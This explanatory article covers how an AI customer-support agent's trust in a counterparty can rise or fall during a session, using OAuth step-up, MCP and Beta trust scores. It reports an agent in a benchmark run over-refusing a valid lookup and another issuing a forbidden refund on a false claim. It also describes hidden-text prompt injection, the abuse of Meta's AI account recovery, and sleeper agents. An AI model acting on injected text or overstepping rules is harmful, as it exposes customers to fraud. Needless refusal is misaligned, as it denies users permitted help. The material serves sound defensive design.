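# How an AI agent's trust in the party it is dealing with should change during a session

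## What a trust level is and why it can change mid-session

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes instructions, gathers more information, decides what to do and does it with little human supervision. It acts through tools, interfaces that let the model look up a record, send a message or move money. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an agent may go back for more data many times before it answers. Some agents deal with the public, so a stranger's messages can lead an agent to use a company's tools. The trust level limits what the agent will do in response to those messages, and it can change during the conversation.

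A shop has a support agent on its website. Someone opens a chat, gives the name Dana and asks about an order for a $240 coat, which was paid for with a card on the account and hasn't been dispatched. A little later, Dana asks to change the delivery address, and then asks for a refund to a new card.

A session is a continuous run of messages and tool calls that share the same context, which is the text the model works from when it picks its next step. Here, the session runs from Dana's first message to the close of the chat and includes the agent's database lookups. Dana is the counterparty, the party the agent is dealing with. The shop is the principal, the organisation the agent acts for and gets its authority from. Chat software blurs this distinction by labelling whoever types as the "user". If Dana sent her own shopping agent to talk to the shop's, she would be her agent's principal,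 and the shop's agent would be its counterparty. Security researchers often use "principal" more widely. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies it to users, agents and services.

Authentication establishes who someone is. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as the process by which a person proves control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a passkey. Authorization determines what that person may do. Dana could log in successfully and still have no right to a refund on a coat she bought three years ago, while a visitor who hasn't logged in may ask about opening hours. The shop's agent can issue refunds, but whether it may issue one at Dana's request is a separate decision.

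### A limit on effects, and where it sits

A trust level is the limit, at a given moment, on what a counterparty may cause the agent to do or disclose. If Dana's level lets her see an order but not redirect it, nothing she types should get the coat sent to a different house. The agent can still be friendly to someone whose level is close to zero. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to look at the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as at what an agent did, and a trust level should be judged the same way. An agent that issued no bad refunds in a week of testing may still have issued one if someone had worded a request differently.

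The simplest way to enforce the limit is for the shop to write its rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to apply them. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in 93 retail tasks. A simulated customer gave an email address that matched a real record and a name that did not, and the agent's instructions required email, name and ZIP code to agree before it disclosed or changed anything. After human checking, success rates across nine models ranged from 12% (gpt-oss-120b) to 73% (Claude Haiku 4.5), with GPT-5.1 at 51%. Some failures may not have been leaks, since an agent also failed if it protected the data without noticing the mismatch. Each model tried each task only once, and several of the nine were small or about a year old. Even so, instructions alone are a weak limit when their success depends this much on the model.

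Models also err toward refusal. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a paper on simulated customers, includes a failed run in which the agent kept refusing to identify a shopper who had already supplied enough for a valid lookup. The agent kept demanding his surname, which his username appears to contain. In another failed run, by contrast, an agent believed a traveller who claimed that the airline had cancelled the flight. Without checking the flight's status, it carried out a cancellation and refund that the rules forbade.

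Lyu and colleagues conclude that deployed systems should use fixed checks in code, which apply regardless of the model's reasoning. The software around the model can inspect each proposed tool call and its arguments before running it. Such checks work only if every way of carrying out the action passes through them. In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery system, which had no working check on where it sent password reset links. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), a person could request a reset link at any email address because the system did not compare that address with the one on the account. Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the exposure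 from April 17 to May 31. Meta's figure of 20,225 accounts is an upper bound, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*.

The service that receives the tool call, such as the shop's payment processor, can also enforce the limit. A persuasive customer would find it hardest to influence enforcement there, but the service can enforce only the restrictions that arrive with the request. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that merely permits sending mail, so the mail service would also deliver to Bob even though it validates the credential properly. Similarly, a payment processor that receives only a permission to issue refunds cannot restrict them to the original card.

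It makes sense for the shop to have code and the payment processor enforce every rule they can, and to leave the remaining judgements to the model. Code can compare two email addresses perfectly, but it is much worse at noticing that a customer's story has changed twice.

### Identity, intentions and the agent's own context

People use "trust" for at least three things that matter to this limit, and events in a session move them separately.

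One part of a trust level is confidence in the party's identity. NIST grades the strength of a login by assurance level, and lets a service raise a session's level partway through by asking for further proof. When Dana types in a code sent to her phone, the shop has better reason to believe that it is talking to the account holder, but it has learned nothing about what the account holder intends to do.

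Confidence in a party's intentions is separate from confidence in its identity, and one can fall as the other rises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test run in which a customer asking for a refund passed the identity check by giving an email and a billing address that matched the record. The same record carried a "critical" risk level, a watchlist flag and notes about past refunds. Knowing who the customer was therefore made the agent stricter, and it concluded that the customer did not qualify and that it should mention a specialised review without disclosing the flags. A request can also lower confidence in someone's intentions. If Dana has just logged in and asks the agent to read out the full number of the card on file, the agent is as sure of her identity as before, but the shop has a reason to be more careful.

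The remaining component is whether the agent itself is working from text that could include something a stranger wrote to steer it. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes a person browsing a web page that carries a malicious advert. The advert's image contains text, too faint or small for a human to notice, that orders a transfer of 100 to a named account. The person's agent reads the screen and mistakes the order for its user's request, even though the user is who they claim to be and has done nothing suspicious. In the shop, the equivalent would be a hostile courier page that the agent opens while tracking the coat. Engineers can record this exposure with integrity labels, which are marks on data or on the whole context that show whether an untrusted source could have influenced it.

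Separating the components matters because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. Asking Dana for a login code settles a doubt about identity. If the doubt is about the courier page, the code does not remove the poisoned context, and the agent may follow a stranger's instruction in the name of a newly verified customer.

### Why one check at the start is not enough

Many support scripts check a customer's identity only once. The customer-service policy in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, requires any two of date of birth, email, phone number and address, and states that there is "no need to verify more than once in a single conversation." Those two details then give access to everything from reading a balance to closing the account. This saves customers from repeated checks, but it also lets anyone who knows a person's date of birth and address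 take the most damaging of these actions as easily as the least damaging.

Conventional security already accounts for part of the problem. NIST's glossary defines session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over after a successful login, and reauthentication, which confirms that the person is still present. Both concern the human side of the session, but with an agent, the party holding the permissions can change too.

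A system typically checks an agent's entitlements once, at login, and gives it a fixed set of privileges. That made sense when software followed code paths that someone had written and could inspect, but an agent's behaviour depends on whatever enters its context. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or find password-reset links, and the text it has just read may determine which it does. Its permissions stay the same after login while the reasons for granting them weaken. Shi and colleagues call this the trust-authorization mismatch.

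Shi and colleagues prove that no verifier can decide in advance, for every agent, whether it would ever break its permissions. Suppose such a verifier existed, and build an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the system's files only if that program stops. Checking that agent would tell us whether the program stops, which computer scientists have known since Turing that no general procedure can do. The proof is sound, but it only rules out certifying every possible agent beforehand. A gate can still refuse a particular action when it arrives. For example, a shop whose agent has no means of paying a new card doesn't need to predict whether the agent would try to. Shi and colleagues conclude by recommending permission management as the most practical source of verifiable constraints.

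Their proposed repair is to recompute the balance for each action. An action goes ahead if

trust ÷ risk ≥ threshold

where trust is the product of several scores, covering such things as where the agent's information came from and how reliable the tool is. Risk is the largest of three numbers: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects spread. In the advert case the web text's low provenance and the transfer's poor fit with what the user was doing bring trust down to 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027. Risk is 1.0 and the threshold 1.5, so the transfer stops.

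The framework's direction is right, but its numbers should not be taken literally. If no trust score can exceed 1, as in the worked examples, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach the 1.5 threshold, and even the most trusted user could not make a transfer without being stopped. Shi and colleagues offer the framework as a way of organising existing work, and it should carry no more weight than that. It also has a gap that matters for the shop, because "intention" in their scheme means the agent's plan, and an authenticated user's words get the highest provenance score, so a verified customer's bad motives do not lower the trust score.

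Permissions can become outdated even when nobody misbehaves. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorized, since another agent may have spent the agreed sum, the owner may have withdrawn permission, or an earlier attempt may already have gone through. If the shop's refund request times out and the agent tries again, Dana might get $480 for a $240 coat even though every login check passed.

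Standards writers have not yet settled how to keep permissions in step with these changes. Booth and colleagues ask readers whether authorization policies can be "dynamically updated when an agent context changes", and the first phase of their project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments received, and NCCoE is inviting more on a rolling basis.

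### What Dana may ask for

The shop's rules below are invented but ordinary. The risk measure from Shi and colleagues is useful as a rough prompt for setting them: who would learn something, can the shop undo it, and how far does it spread?

| Request | Identity | Intentions | The agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy, opening hours | No check | No check | No restriction |
| Where is my order? | Two details that match the account | No sign of fishing for other people's data | Outside text allowed; the answer goes only to this chat |
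| Refund to the original card | Two details that match the account | Order qualifies; no unresolved warning signs | No outside text could have prompted the request |
| New delivery address, before dispatch | Login during this session | No unresolved warning signs | Address comes from Dana's own messages, and she confirms it |
| Refund to a new card | Strong, recent proof, given for this request | Order qualifies; a member of staff reviews any doubt | No outside text since that proof |

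The confirmation step in the fourth row follows the instructions for a retail account desk in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), where the agent restates a new address and waits for a yes. This catches typing errors but does little against an impostor, who will confirm an address of their own, so the row also requires a login.

The two refunds show why the shop cannot base its policy on a single score. A refund to the original card is of little use to a thief who has broken into Dana's account, so it needs only modest proof of identity. The shop's worry there is a genuine customer making a false claim. With a new card, the shop also has to worry about a thief, because the person asking supplies the destination, as in the Instagram case. It therefore needs good evidence both that the person is Dana and that the claim is true.

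Each of Dana's three requests is common, but carried out in order, they would send the coat to an address and the refund to a card, neither of which the shop had seen before the chat. The shop can take account of this by running checks at the moment of each action. If the agent has already told her that the refund is on its way, though, the shop also has to deal with that promise.

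## Raising trust by asking for stronger proof of identity

Dana has given two details that match the account, and the agent has told her where her coat is. Those details aren't enough to change the delivery address, so when she asks for a new one, the shop can refuse, pass her to a member of staff, or ask her to log in. The last option is called step-up authentication, which means asking for stronger or more recent proof of identity before a sensitive action. Banks do it when a customer who has been reading their balance tries to pay someone new.

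### How the OAuth challenge works

OAuth is the standard that most web services use to let a program act on someone's behalf. An authorization server, here the shop's login service, checks who the person is and issues an access token, a string that lets its holder call a service within stated limits. The token's scope is the list of operations it permits. The client is the program that holds the token, here the software that runs the shop's agent. The resource server is the service that accepts the token, here the shop's order system.

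*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), a standard better known as RFC 9470, defines a way for an order system to reject a valid token because the login behind it is too weak or too old. In one example, an online shop requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold that its own system calculates at the time, so the login service could not have known in advance what the purchase would need.

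The exchange has six steps:

1. The client calls the order system with its current token.
2. The order system finds the login behind the token inadequate and replies with HTTP status 401 and the error code `insufficient_user_authentication`. The reply also describes an adequate login. The field `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference, and `max_age` gives the longest acceptable time, in seconds, since the person last logged in.
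3. The client sends the person's browser to the authorization server and copies those fields into the request.
4. The person logs in as required, and the authorization server issues a new token that carries a record of the login.
5. The client repeats its original call with the new token.
6. The order system checks the record against its rule and carries out the request.

Only an active login, in which the person responds to a prompt, counts towards `max_age`. A browser session left over from yesterday's login is not a new login.

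The new token records the login in two fields. `acr` (authentication context class reference) names the kind of login, and `auth_time` gives the time it happened. The authorization server sets both at login, and renewing the token does not change them. An agent's software may renew a token many times during a long job, so a one-minute-old token can rest on a nine-hour-old login. The login also ages while a single token is in use. Bertocci and Campbell's sample token was issued two seconds after the login and lasts about 47 minutes. Just before it expires, the token is still fully valid, but whoever logged in may have left long ago.

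The order system can conclude from these two fields that someone passed this kind of login as Dana at this time. It can't conclude that the same person is typing in the chat, or that Dana wants the coat sent to this address. `acr` values also have no universal order of strength. Bertocci and Campbell call "level" and "step up" metaphors, and the shop has to agree with its login service on what each value means.

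OpenID Connect, the login layer that many services add to OAuth, also treats the two fields in the challenge differently. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, an authorization server may try to satisfy `acr_values` but must attempt a new login once `max_age` has passed. If a server ignored `acr_values` and kept issuing tokens from the same weak login, the client would keep getting the same challenge, so RFC 9470 recommends that the server return an error when it can't meet the request. The order system should still make the check in step 6 every time, since a new token isn't evidence that the login behind it met the rule.

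A challenge can also reveal which accounts are worth attacking, if the shop demands a stronger login only from certain customers. Bertocci and Campbell warn about this. The shop can avoid it by attaching the rule to the action, so that every address change needs a recent login.

### Why a wider permission is not a fresh login

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside services. MCP has a step-up flow that looks almost the same as the OAuth challenge, but it obtains broader permissions rather than stronger proof of identity. Under MCP's *Authorization* specification, a server that receives a token without the necessary scope should reply with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and name the scope it needs. The client adds that scope to those it requested before,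 sends the user to authorize the larger set, and retries the call a few times at most.

| | Authentication step-up (RFC 9470) | Authorization step-up (MCP) |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The login is too weak or too old | The token lacks a permission |
| Reply | 401 `insufficient_user_authentication` | 403 `insufficient_scope` |
| What the server asks for | `acr_values`, `max_age` | `scope` |
| What the new token adds | A record of a new login | A longer list of operations |

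Suppose the shop used the MCP flow for Dana's address change, withholding a redirect scope until she asked for the change. She approves the scope and the order system changes the address. Then she walks away from her laptop in a café and someone else sits down. The shop raised its trust for one request, but a scope doesn't weaken with time, so the next redirect goes through without a new approval for as long as the software can renew the token.

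The approval may not have involved a login. MCP lets whoever builds the authorization server decide how it works, and a server that still recognises Dana's browser may show her only an "Approve" button.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using a scope that its user granted three hours earlier. The token is still valid, so the call goes through. If the only concern is that the user may have gone home, a server that asks for a wider scope makes the situation worse, because it gives the agent more power when nobody may be watching.

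WorkOS has a commercial interest in this gap, but the official texts confirm it. The specification's list of the standards MCP authorization is based on does not include RFC 9470. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post announcing the July 2026 release lists four changes to authorization, which concern how clients register and how they confirm which server they are dealing with, not the age of a login. The draft text on the Model Context Protocol site still describes step-up only in terms of scope.

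The shop's order system could send an RFC 9470 challenge over MCP anyway. But in MCP a 401 means that a token is missing or invalid, so a client that doesn't support RFC 9470 might just renew its token and try again. The new token would have the same `auth_time`, so the order system would refuse it too. The shop can prevent this in its own website's chat, where it controls the client, but not in agents that customers bring.

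### Failures in working software

Both kinds of step-up need a client that can reopen an authorization page in the middle of a task and then continue. gurudatta-stripe (2026), in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, reported that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could not do this. When a server refused a call for lack of scope, Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to approve the missing permission, so the user had to log out fully and consent again. Someone who offered to pass the report to Cursor's team said they were struggling to find a server to test it with, because every server they used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account. If that is typical, many agents start with all of the user's permissions and never need to step up.

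The cloud version of the same product had a more basic fault. According to *Cursor Cloud Agents bug in OAuth scope handling* (2026), it requested no scopes even when it first connected, although the desktop editor worked correctly.

A client that does reopen the page can still get stuck. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test of the official TypeScript SDK for MCP against a server with two tools, one for reading employee records and one for changing them. The client connected with the read scope, and the first tool worked. When the client called the second tool, the server asked for the write scope. The client requested only that scope and received a token that no longer permitted reading. The next read failed, so the client requested the read scope and lost the write scope, and the browser kept opening for approval.

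The cause was code that replaced the old list of scopes with the new one instead of merging them. Soormally also found the specification at the time unclear. One part recommended that servers repeat the scopes a client already had, while the security advice was to name only the scopes the operation needed, and nothing instructed clients to merge the lists. His company, WunderGraph, added a setting that makes its server repeat the old scopes for clients that don't merge them.

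The current specification makes the client responsible for merging scopes and calls for a limit on retries, but not all products follow it yet. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* explains that Claude combines the newly requested scope with those the server advertised when it was first connected, but that scopes from an earlier step-up "aren't reliably carried forward", so servers should repeat them. According to WunderGraph's documentation, most MCP clients, including Claude Code, did not yet support step-up as of April 2026. The protocol does allow it, since the Inspector, the Model Context Protocol project's own testing tool, can re-authorize mid-session and retry the failed request without dropping the connection.

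These are individual reports, several of them from companies that sell related products, so they don't show how common the failures are. The failures affect login checks as well as scopes, because a client that can't reopen an authorization page during a session can't complete an RFC 9470 challenge. The shop has to decide beforehand what to do when a client can't complete one. A reasonable fallback is to refuse the address change, still let Dana see her order, and offer her help from a member of staff.

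A server can also cause the problem by putting a refusal such as "please sign in" in an ordinary successful response. Anthropic warns developers about this. Claude passes the text to the model as the tool's result, and no login prompt appears. The model then has to handle a security check in conversation, and the obvious way to do that is to ask the customer for a password.

### Keeping the proof out of the chat

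A password or login code typed into the chat becomes part of the model's context and may end up in logs. Hostile text in the same context could steer the model into repeating the password or code elsewhere. The agent would also have to judge from a message whether the check had succeeded, and anyone can type that they have logged in. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page, which covers how a server asks the user for something during a tool call, gives "I am joe@example.com" as an example of input that a server should not accept as proof of identity.

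Under the same specification, servers must not use forms in the client to collect passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. *URL Elicitation deep dive* (Barbettini, 2026) explains that "some interactions are too sensitive to be chat messages." Servers must instead use "URL mode", in which the client shows the user the full web address, asks for consent and opens the page in a browser that neither the client nor the model can inspect.

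The server answers the tool call with a request for input that contains the address. If Dana agrees to open it, the client sends back `accept`, which means only that she agreed. She could still close the page without reading it. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let the server notify the client when the user had finished. The July 2026 version removed that notice, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so the client now finds out by repeating the original call, and the server then checks its own records. This suits a security check well because the evidence goes from the login page to the order system, and the model learns only whether the call succeeded. If the model wrongly claims that Dana has verified herself, the claim doesn't affect the result.

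Servers may send URL mode requests only to clients that declare support for them. URL mode has no field for how recently the person must have logged in, so the shop's own page has to enforce that. The specification also forbids servers from using URL mode as a substitute for MCP authorization. WorkOS interprets this as still allowing servers to ask an already authorized user for a confirmation, which seems right, but the specification doesn't explicitly distinguish confirmation from authorization.

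### Five minutes for Dana's new address

Suppose the shop sets `max_age` to 300 seconds for address changes, and Dana logged in when she opened the chat. When the agent submits the new address, the order system replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication", max_age="300"
```

The whole session might run like this:

| Time | Event | Age of login | Result |
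|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Dana logs in | 0 s | She can see her order |
| 14:12:31 | The agent submits the address Dana has confirmed | 751 s | The order system sends the challenge |
| 14:13:10 | Dana logs in again on the shop's page | 0 s | The login service issues a new token |
| 14:13:12 | The agent's software repeats the call | 2 s | The order system changes the address |
| 14:16:00 | Someone in the chat asks for a refund to a new card | 170 s | The login is recent enough |
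| 14:40:00 | The software renews the token and submits another address | 1,610 s | The order system sends the challenge again |

At 14:13:12 the order system has to check the age of the login, whether the coat has since left the warehouse, and whether the new token belongs to Dana's account. Without that last check, a stranger in her chat could log in to their own account and present a fresh token from it.

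The limit has to suit the speed of the agent. An example challenge in RFC 9470 uses a `max_age` of five seconds, but a language model can easily take longer than that to produce its next step. The retry would then arrive with a stale login and Dana would have to log in again, which a five-minute limit avoids.

General limits on session length don't serve the same purpose. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), revised in 2025, recommend that services at the middle of three assurance levels ask people to log in again at least every 24 hours, and after an hour without activity. At the top level, the limit is 12 hours, with a recommended 15 minutes for inactivity. Dana's first login was less than 13 minutes old when she asked for the address change, so it would have met the limits at both levels.

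The refund request at 14:16 shows why checking only the age of the login is not enough. Dana logged in to change an address, but the token doesn't record that purpose. For the rest of the five minutes, the same login would allow a refund to any card, whether Dana asked for it or a web page prompted the agent to request it.

### One proof for one action

The shop needs an approval that covers only this refund. WorkOS recommends making each approval short-lived, usable only once, and tied to the user, a fresh login and the exact operation, including a hash of the operation's details. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing a single digit of the data changes the fingerprint.

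When the agent proposes to refund $240 to a card ending in 4417, the order system stores a fingerprint of the order number, the amount and the card. Dana's browser opens a page that reads "Refund $240.00 to card ending 4417" and asks her to log in. When the agent repeats the call, the order system computes the fingerprint again, and the fingerprint of a request for $2,400 or for another card won't match the stored one. Without this check, an agent could get approval for something harmless and use it for something else.

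The fingerprint guarantees that the order system carries out what it stored, but not that Dana understood what she approved, so the page has to show her the stored details in plain words. The shop's code should write those words, because a summary written by the model could describe a different refund from the one in the record.

Since 2019, European Union payment law has required the code that authenticates an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. A change to either makes the code invalid.

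Approvals should expire because an agent may act on one long after it was given. A job that stalls in a queue overnight could resume in the morning with yesterday's approval, when Dana may have changed her mind or solved the problem another way. Expiry also lowers the trust level again without anyone having to decide to, and it works alongside cancelling a token early. Similarly, RFC 9470 allows a client to keep its ordinary token for routine calls and use a stronger, shorter-lived one for a single request.

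Single-use approvals also have to handle the timeouts that can lead to a double refund. When the agent repeats a call that has already gone through, the order system should return the result of the first attempt. If it only rejected the used approval, the agent might ask Dana to approve a refund she already has.

### When the counterparty is another agent

If Dana sends a shopping agent to change the address, the shop has to establish which software it is dealing with and whether Dana is behind the request. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 to let agents from different companies give each other tasks, has a task state called `auth-required`. The shop's agent can pause the task in this state, describe the authorization it needs, and continue when the authorization arrives. Dana's agent would pass the shop's request on to her, and she would log in on the shop's page.

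The state only marks a pause. It doesn't specify how strong or recent the proof must be, or show whether a person supplied it, so the shop still needs its own rule on how old a login can be and its own approval record.

Dana's agent may also be able to pass the check without her. If it reads her email, it can pick up a code that the shop sends there. If it controls a browser in which she is still logged in, it can press "Approve". NIST's guidelines rule out email for login codes because receiving an email doesn't prove possession of a particular device. A passkey is a login key that a phone or computer holds and typically unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN, so a person has to take part unless the agent can unlock it too.

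Many agents have no person available to authenticate. A supplier's ordering agent, for example, identifies itself to the shop with a secret key. Its signature proves that something with access to the key sent the message, but not that anyone at the supplier approved it or that the agent hasn't just read a hostile document. Asking it to sign again adds almost nothing, since a hijacked agent can still use the key. The `acr` and `auth_time` fields in RFC 9470 don't help either, because they describe a user's login and here no user has logged in. MCP allows for this case by letting clients that act on their own behalf give up when a server asks for more scope, whereas clients that act for a user should try to obtain it.

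Suppose the supplier's agent asks the shop to pay future invoices into a new bank account. Useful further proof would come from a source the agent doesn't control. For example, the shop could use contact details it had on file before the conversation to ask a named person in the supplier's finance department to approve the new account number. A year of correct invoices wouldn't replace that approval. If the shop can't reach anyone, it can keep accepting orders from the agent and paying the old account.

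### Passing the check for someone else

A genuine login can give the wrong person access. The MCP specification describes an attack in which Alice asks a trustworthy server to connect to an outside service and receives a link for authorizing the connection. She gets Bob, who uses the same server, to open the link instead, and he believes he is authorizing his own connection. The server then attaches Bob's access to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the link also started the request, for instance by comparing the account logged in to the browser with the account behind the client's token.

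An attacker can gain a customer's trust level without logging in. For example, the attacker opens a chat with an online shop's agent and claims to be Dana, a customer. The agent sends a login link, which the attacker forwards to the real Dana with a message asking her to confirm her delivery. She logs in on the shop's genuine page. If the shop checks only that the name in the chat matches the account, it gives the attacker's chat Dana's trust level. The shop can prevent this by accepting the login only from the browser that holds the chat, but then a customer who chats on a laptop can't log in on a phone.

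An attacker can also build a copy of the login page and pass on whatever Dana types into it. A six-digit code offers little protection, since the attacker can enter it on the real page within seconds. NIST calls a login phishing-resistant if it keeps the secret from an impostor without relying on the person to be alert. This definition excludes any method in which people type in a code. Passkeys qualify because the browser ties each signature to the website's real domain, so a signature made on the copied page won't work on the real one. Under the guidelines, services at the middle assurance level must offer a phishing-resistant option, and those at the top level must require one.

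Stronger proof of identity doesn't help if an attacker has an easier way in. An attacker who can't use Dana's passkey may tell the agent that her phone is lost. If the agent can then send a recovery link to a new email address, as in the Instagram case, the passkey gives no protection. Account recovery needs to be about as hard to abuse as the login it replaces.

Even a perfect login doesn't protect the shop from a customer who is lying or has been lied to. A caller posing as the shop's fraud department could tell Dana that her refund is at risk and that she must move it to a "safe" card. She asks the agent for the change, logs in with her passkey, and approves "Refund $240.00 to card ending 4417" because the caller has told her to expect that message. The login is recent, the approval matches the refund, and the person is Dana. A customer who falsely claims that her coat never arrived would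 also pass these checks. The shop would have to find any sign of trouble in what the customer asks for and how she asks.

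## Lowering trust after a suspicious request

Dana has logged in and asks the agent to read out the full number of the card on file. The agent refuses because the shop never discloses card numbers. A minute later she asks for the refund to go to a new card, and the shop has to decide whether the earlier request should count against her. An impostor might well ask for a card number, but so might an honest customer who owns three cards and can't remember which one she used.

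A downgrade is a reduction in the trust level during a session. It usually starts with a flag, which is a mark that a detector puts on a request or a whole session. The detector can be a rule in code, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or the agent's own judgement. How far the shop should lower Dana's trust level depends on how much evidence a flag provides, which is often less than it seems.

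### How much one flag proves

Suppose 1% of the shop's chats are hostile, and its detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 chats, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged chats, or about 15%, are hostile.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. The detector flags hostile chats at 18 times the rate of honest ones (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of hostility by 18:

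| Independent flags | Odds, hostile to honest | Chance that the chat is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 2 | 324 to 99 | 77% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 99 | 98% |

The share of chats that are hostile matters as much as the detector's accuracy, and the shop probably doesn't know that share. A single flag raises the chance that a chat is hostile to less than 2% if one chat in 1,000 is hostile, but to 67% if one in ten is.

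The jump from 15% to 77% also requires the flags to be independent, meaning that an honest customer who has triggered the detector once is no more likely than any other honest customer to trigger it again. Usually she is much more likely to. If the detector rereads the whole chat after each message, it may flag the same sentence several times. An unusual but innocent situation can also lead to several odd requests. Someone who has just moved house and lost a wallet will want a new address and a new card, and may ask which card is on file. If the detector flags 60% of honest customers again after flagging them once, and 95% of hostile ones, the chance that a customer flagged twice is hostile is only 22%.

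*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists legitimate work that OpenAI's cybersecurity classifier has flagged in Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding agent. Examples include reviewing how a system stores its secrets, assessing a known vulnerability in a software library, and writing a fuzz harness, which feeds unexpected input to a program to find bugs. The warning that users see mentions "multiple flags", but a security engineer may do such work all day, so ten flags on one engineer's ordinary work are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

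Flags are stronger evidence when they come from detectors that look at different things. A classifier that reads Dana's messages will tend to make different mistakes from a check against a list of cards that thieves have used before, so a hit from both is much stronger evidence than two alarms from the classifier.

### Keeping a score of good and bad events

Some systems keep a running score instead of reacting to each event separately. A common choice is the Beta score:

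trust = α ÷ (α + β)

α is one plus the number of good events and β is one plus the number of bad ones, so a stranger's score starts at 0.5. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes what someone should believe about an unknown probability after seeing some results. Here, that is the probability that the party's next action will be acceptable, and the score is the distribution's average.

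A designer can make trust fall faster than it rises by counting each bad event more than once:

| History | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 18 good events | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The same, then one bad event counted once | 19 | 2 | 0.90 |
| The same, but with the bad event counted ten times | 19 | 11 | 0.63 |
| 190 more good events after that | 209 | 11 | 0.95 |

With the tenfold penalty, a single bad event costs as much trust as 190 good ones can restore.

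*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule of slow gains and sharp losses to protect teams of AI agents that write code together from sleeper agents, members that behave well until a certain trigger and then turn malicious. A small, fast model reads each instruction that one agent sends another and lets the clearly harmless ones through. A jury of other agents votes on the rest, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The verdict updates the Beta score, with a heavy penalty for unsafe behaviour and extra weight for critical tasks. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts its connections and starts a replacement in the same role without the old agent's memory.

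They tested DynaTrust in four multi-agent frameworks with five language models, mixing ordinary programming exercises with malicious triggers at five to one. For comparison, they also tried isolating an agent the first time it failed a check:

| Method | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
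| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate isolation blocked slightly more attacks but reduced completed work by 19 points. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7% of attacks. The 41.7% improvement over AgentShield reported in the paper's abstract doesn't match these averages. When Li, Hu and colleagues removed only the trust history, the system blocked fewer attacks (75% to 88%, depending on the framework and model) and wrongly flagged more ordinary tasks (4% to 11%).

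DynaTrust's results would be worse in a shop. One in six test items was an attack. If the share of blocked attacks is taken as the detection rate, a DynaTrust flag would be right about 89% of the time in the test, but only about 30% of the time if 1% of items were hostile. Programming exercises and requests for malicious code are also easier to tell apart than honest and dishonest refund claims.

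Another difficulty is that a party with a good record can misbehave several times before its score falls far. With the tenfold penalty, the party with 18 good events would need five bad ones to fall below 0.3, whereas a newcomer would drop to 0.08 after one. Li, Hu and colleagues followed a sleeper agent through 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Its score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the system isolated it only at turn 69. That delay may be acceptable where a separate check can block each bad instruction, but a shop that relied on the score alone could have paid several fraudulent refunds by then.

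The score also treats every bad event as proven. If the shop's flags are right 15% of the time, adding 1.5 to β for each flag would be more accurate than adding 10. The score of the party in the table would then fall from 0.95 to 0.88.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beta score only for recovery. It gives every party and every piece of information a numbered level, where a lower number means a more trusted party or more sensitive information. A party can't see information whose number is lower than its own. If a party misuses level-2 information, a supervising model immediately moves that party to level 3, whatever its record, and the party can no longer see any level-2 information.

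To restore a party's trust, the supervising model promotes it by one level if the Beta score of its latest 100 operations exceeds a threshold, for example 0.98. If every operation counted equally, 49 faultless ones would be enough. But operations on more sensitive information count for more, with a weight of c × e^(−k × level), where c and k are positive constants. If both are 1, an operation at level 0 counts as 1 and one at level 3 as about 0.05, so even 100 faultless operations at level 3 would bring the score only to 0.86. Under a rule like this, a customer could not gain permission for a refund to a new card by asking about opening hours a hundred times.

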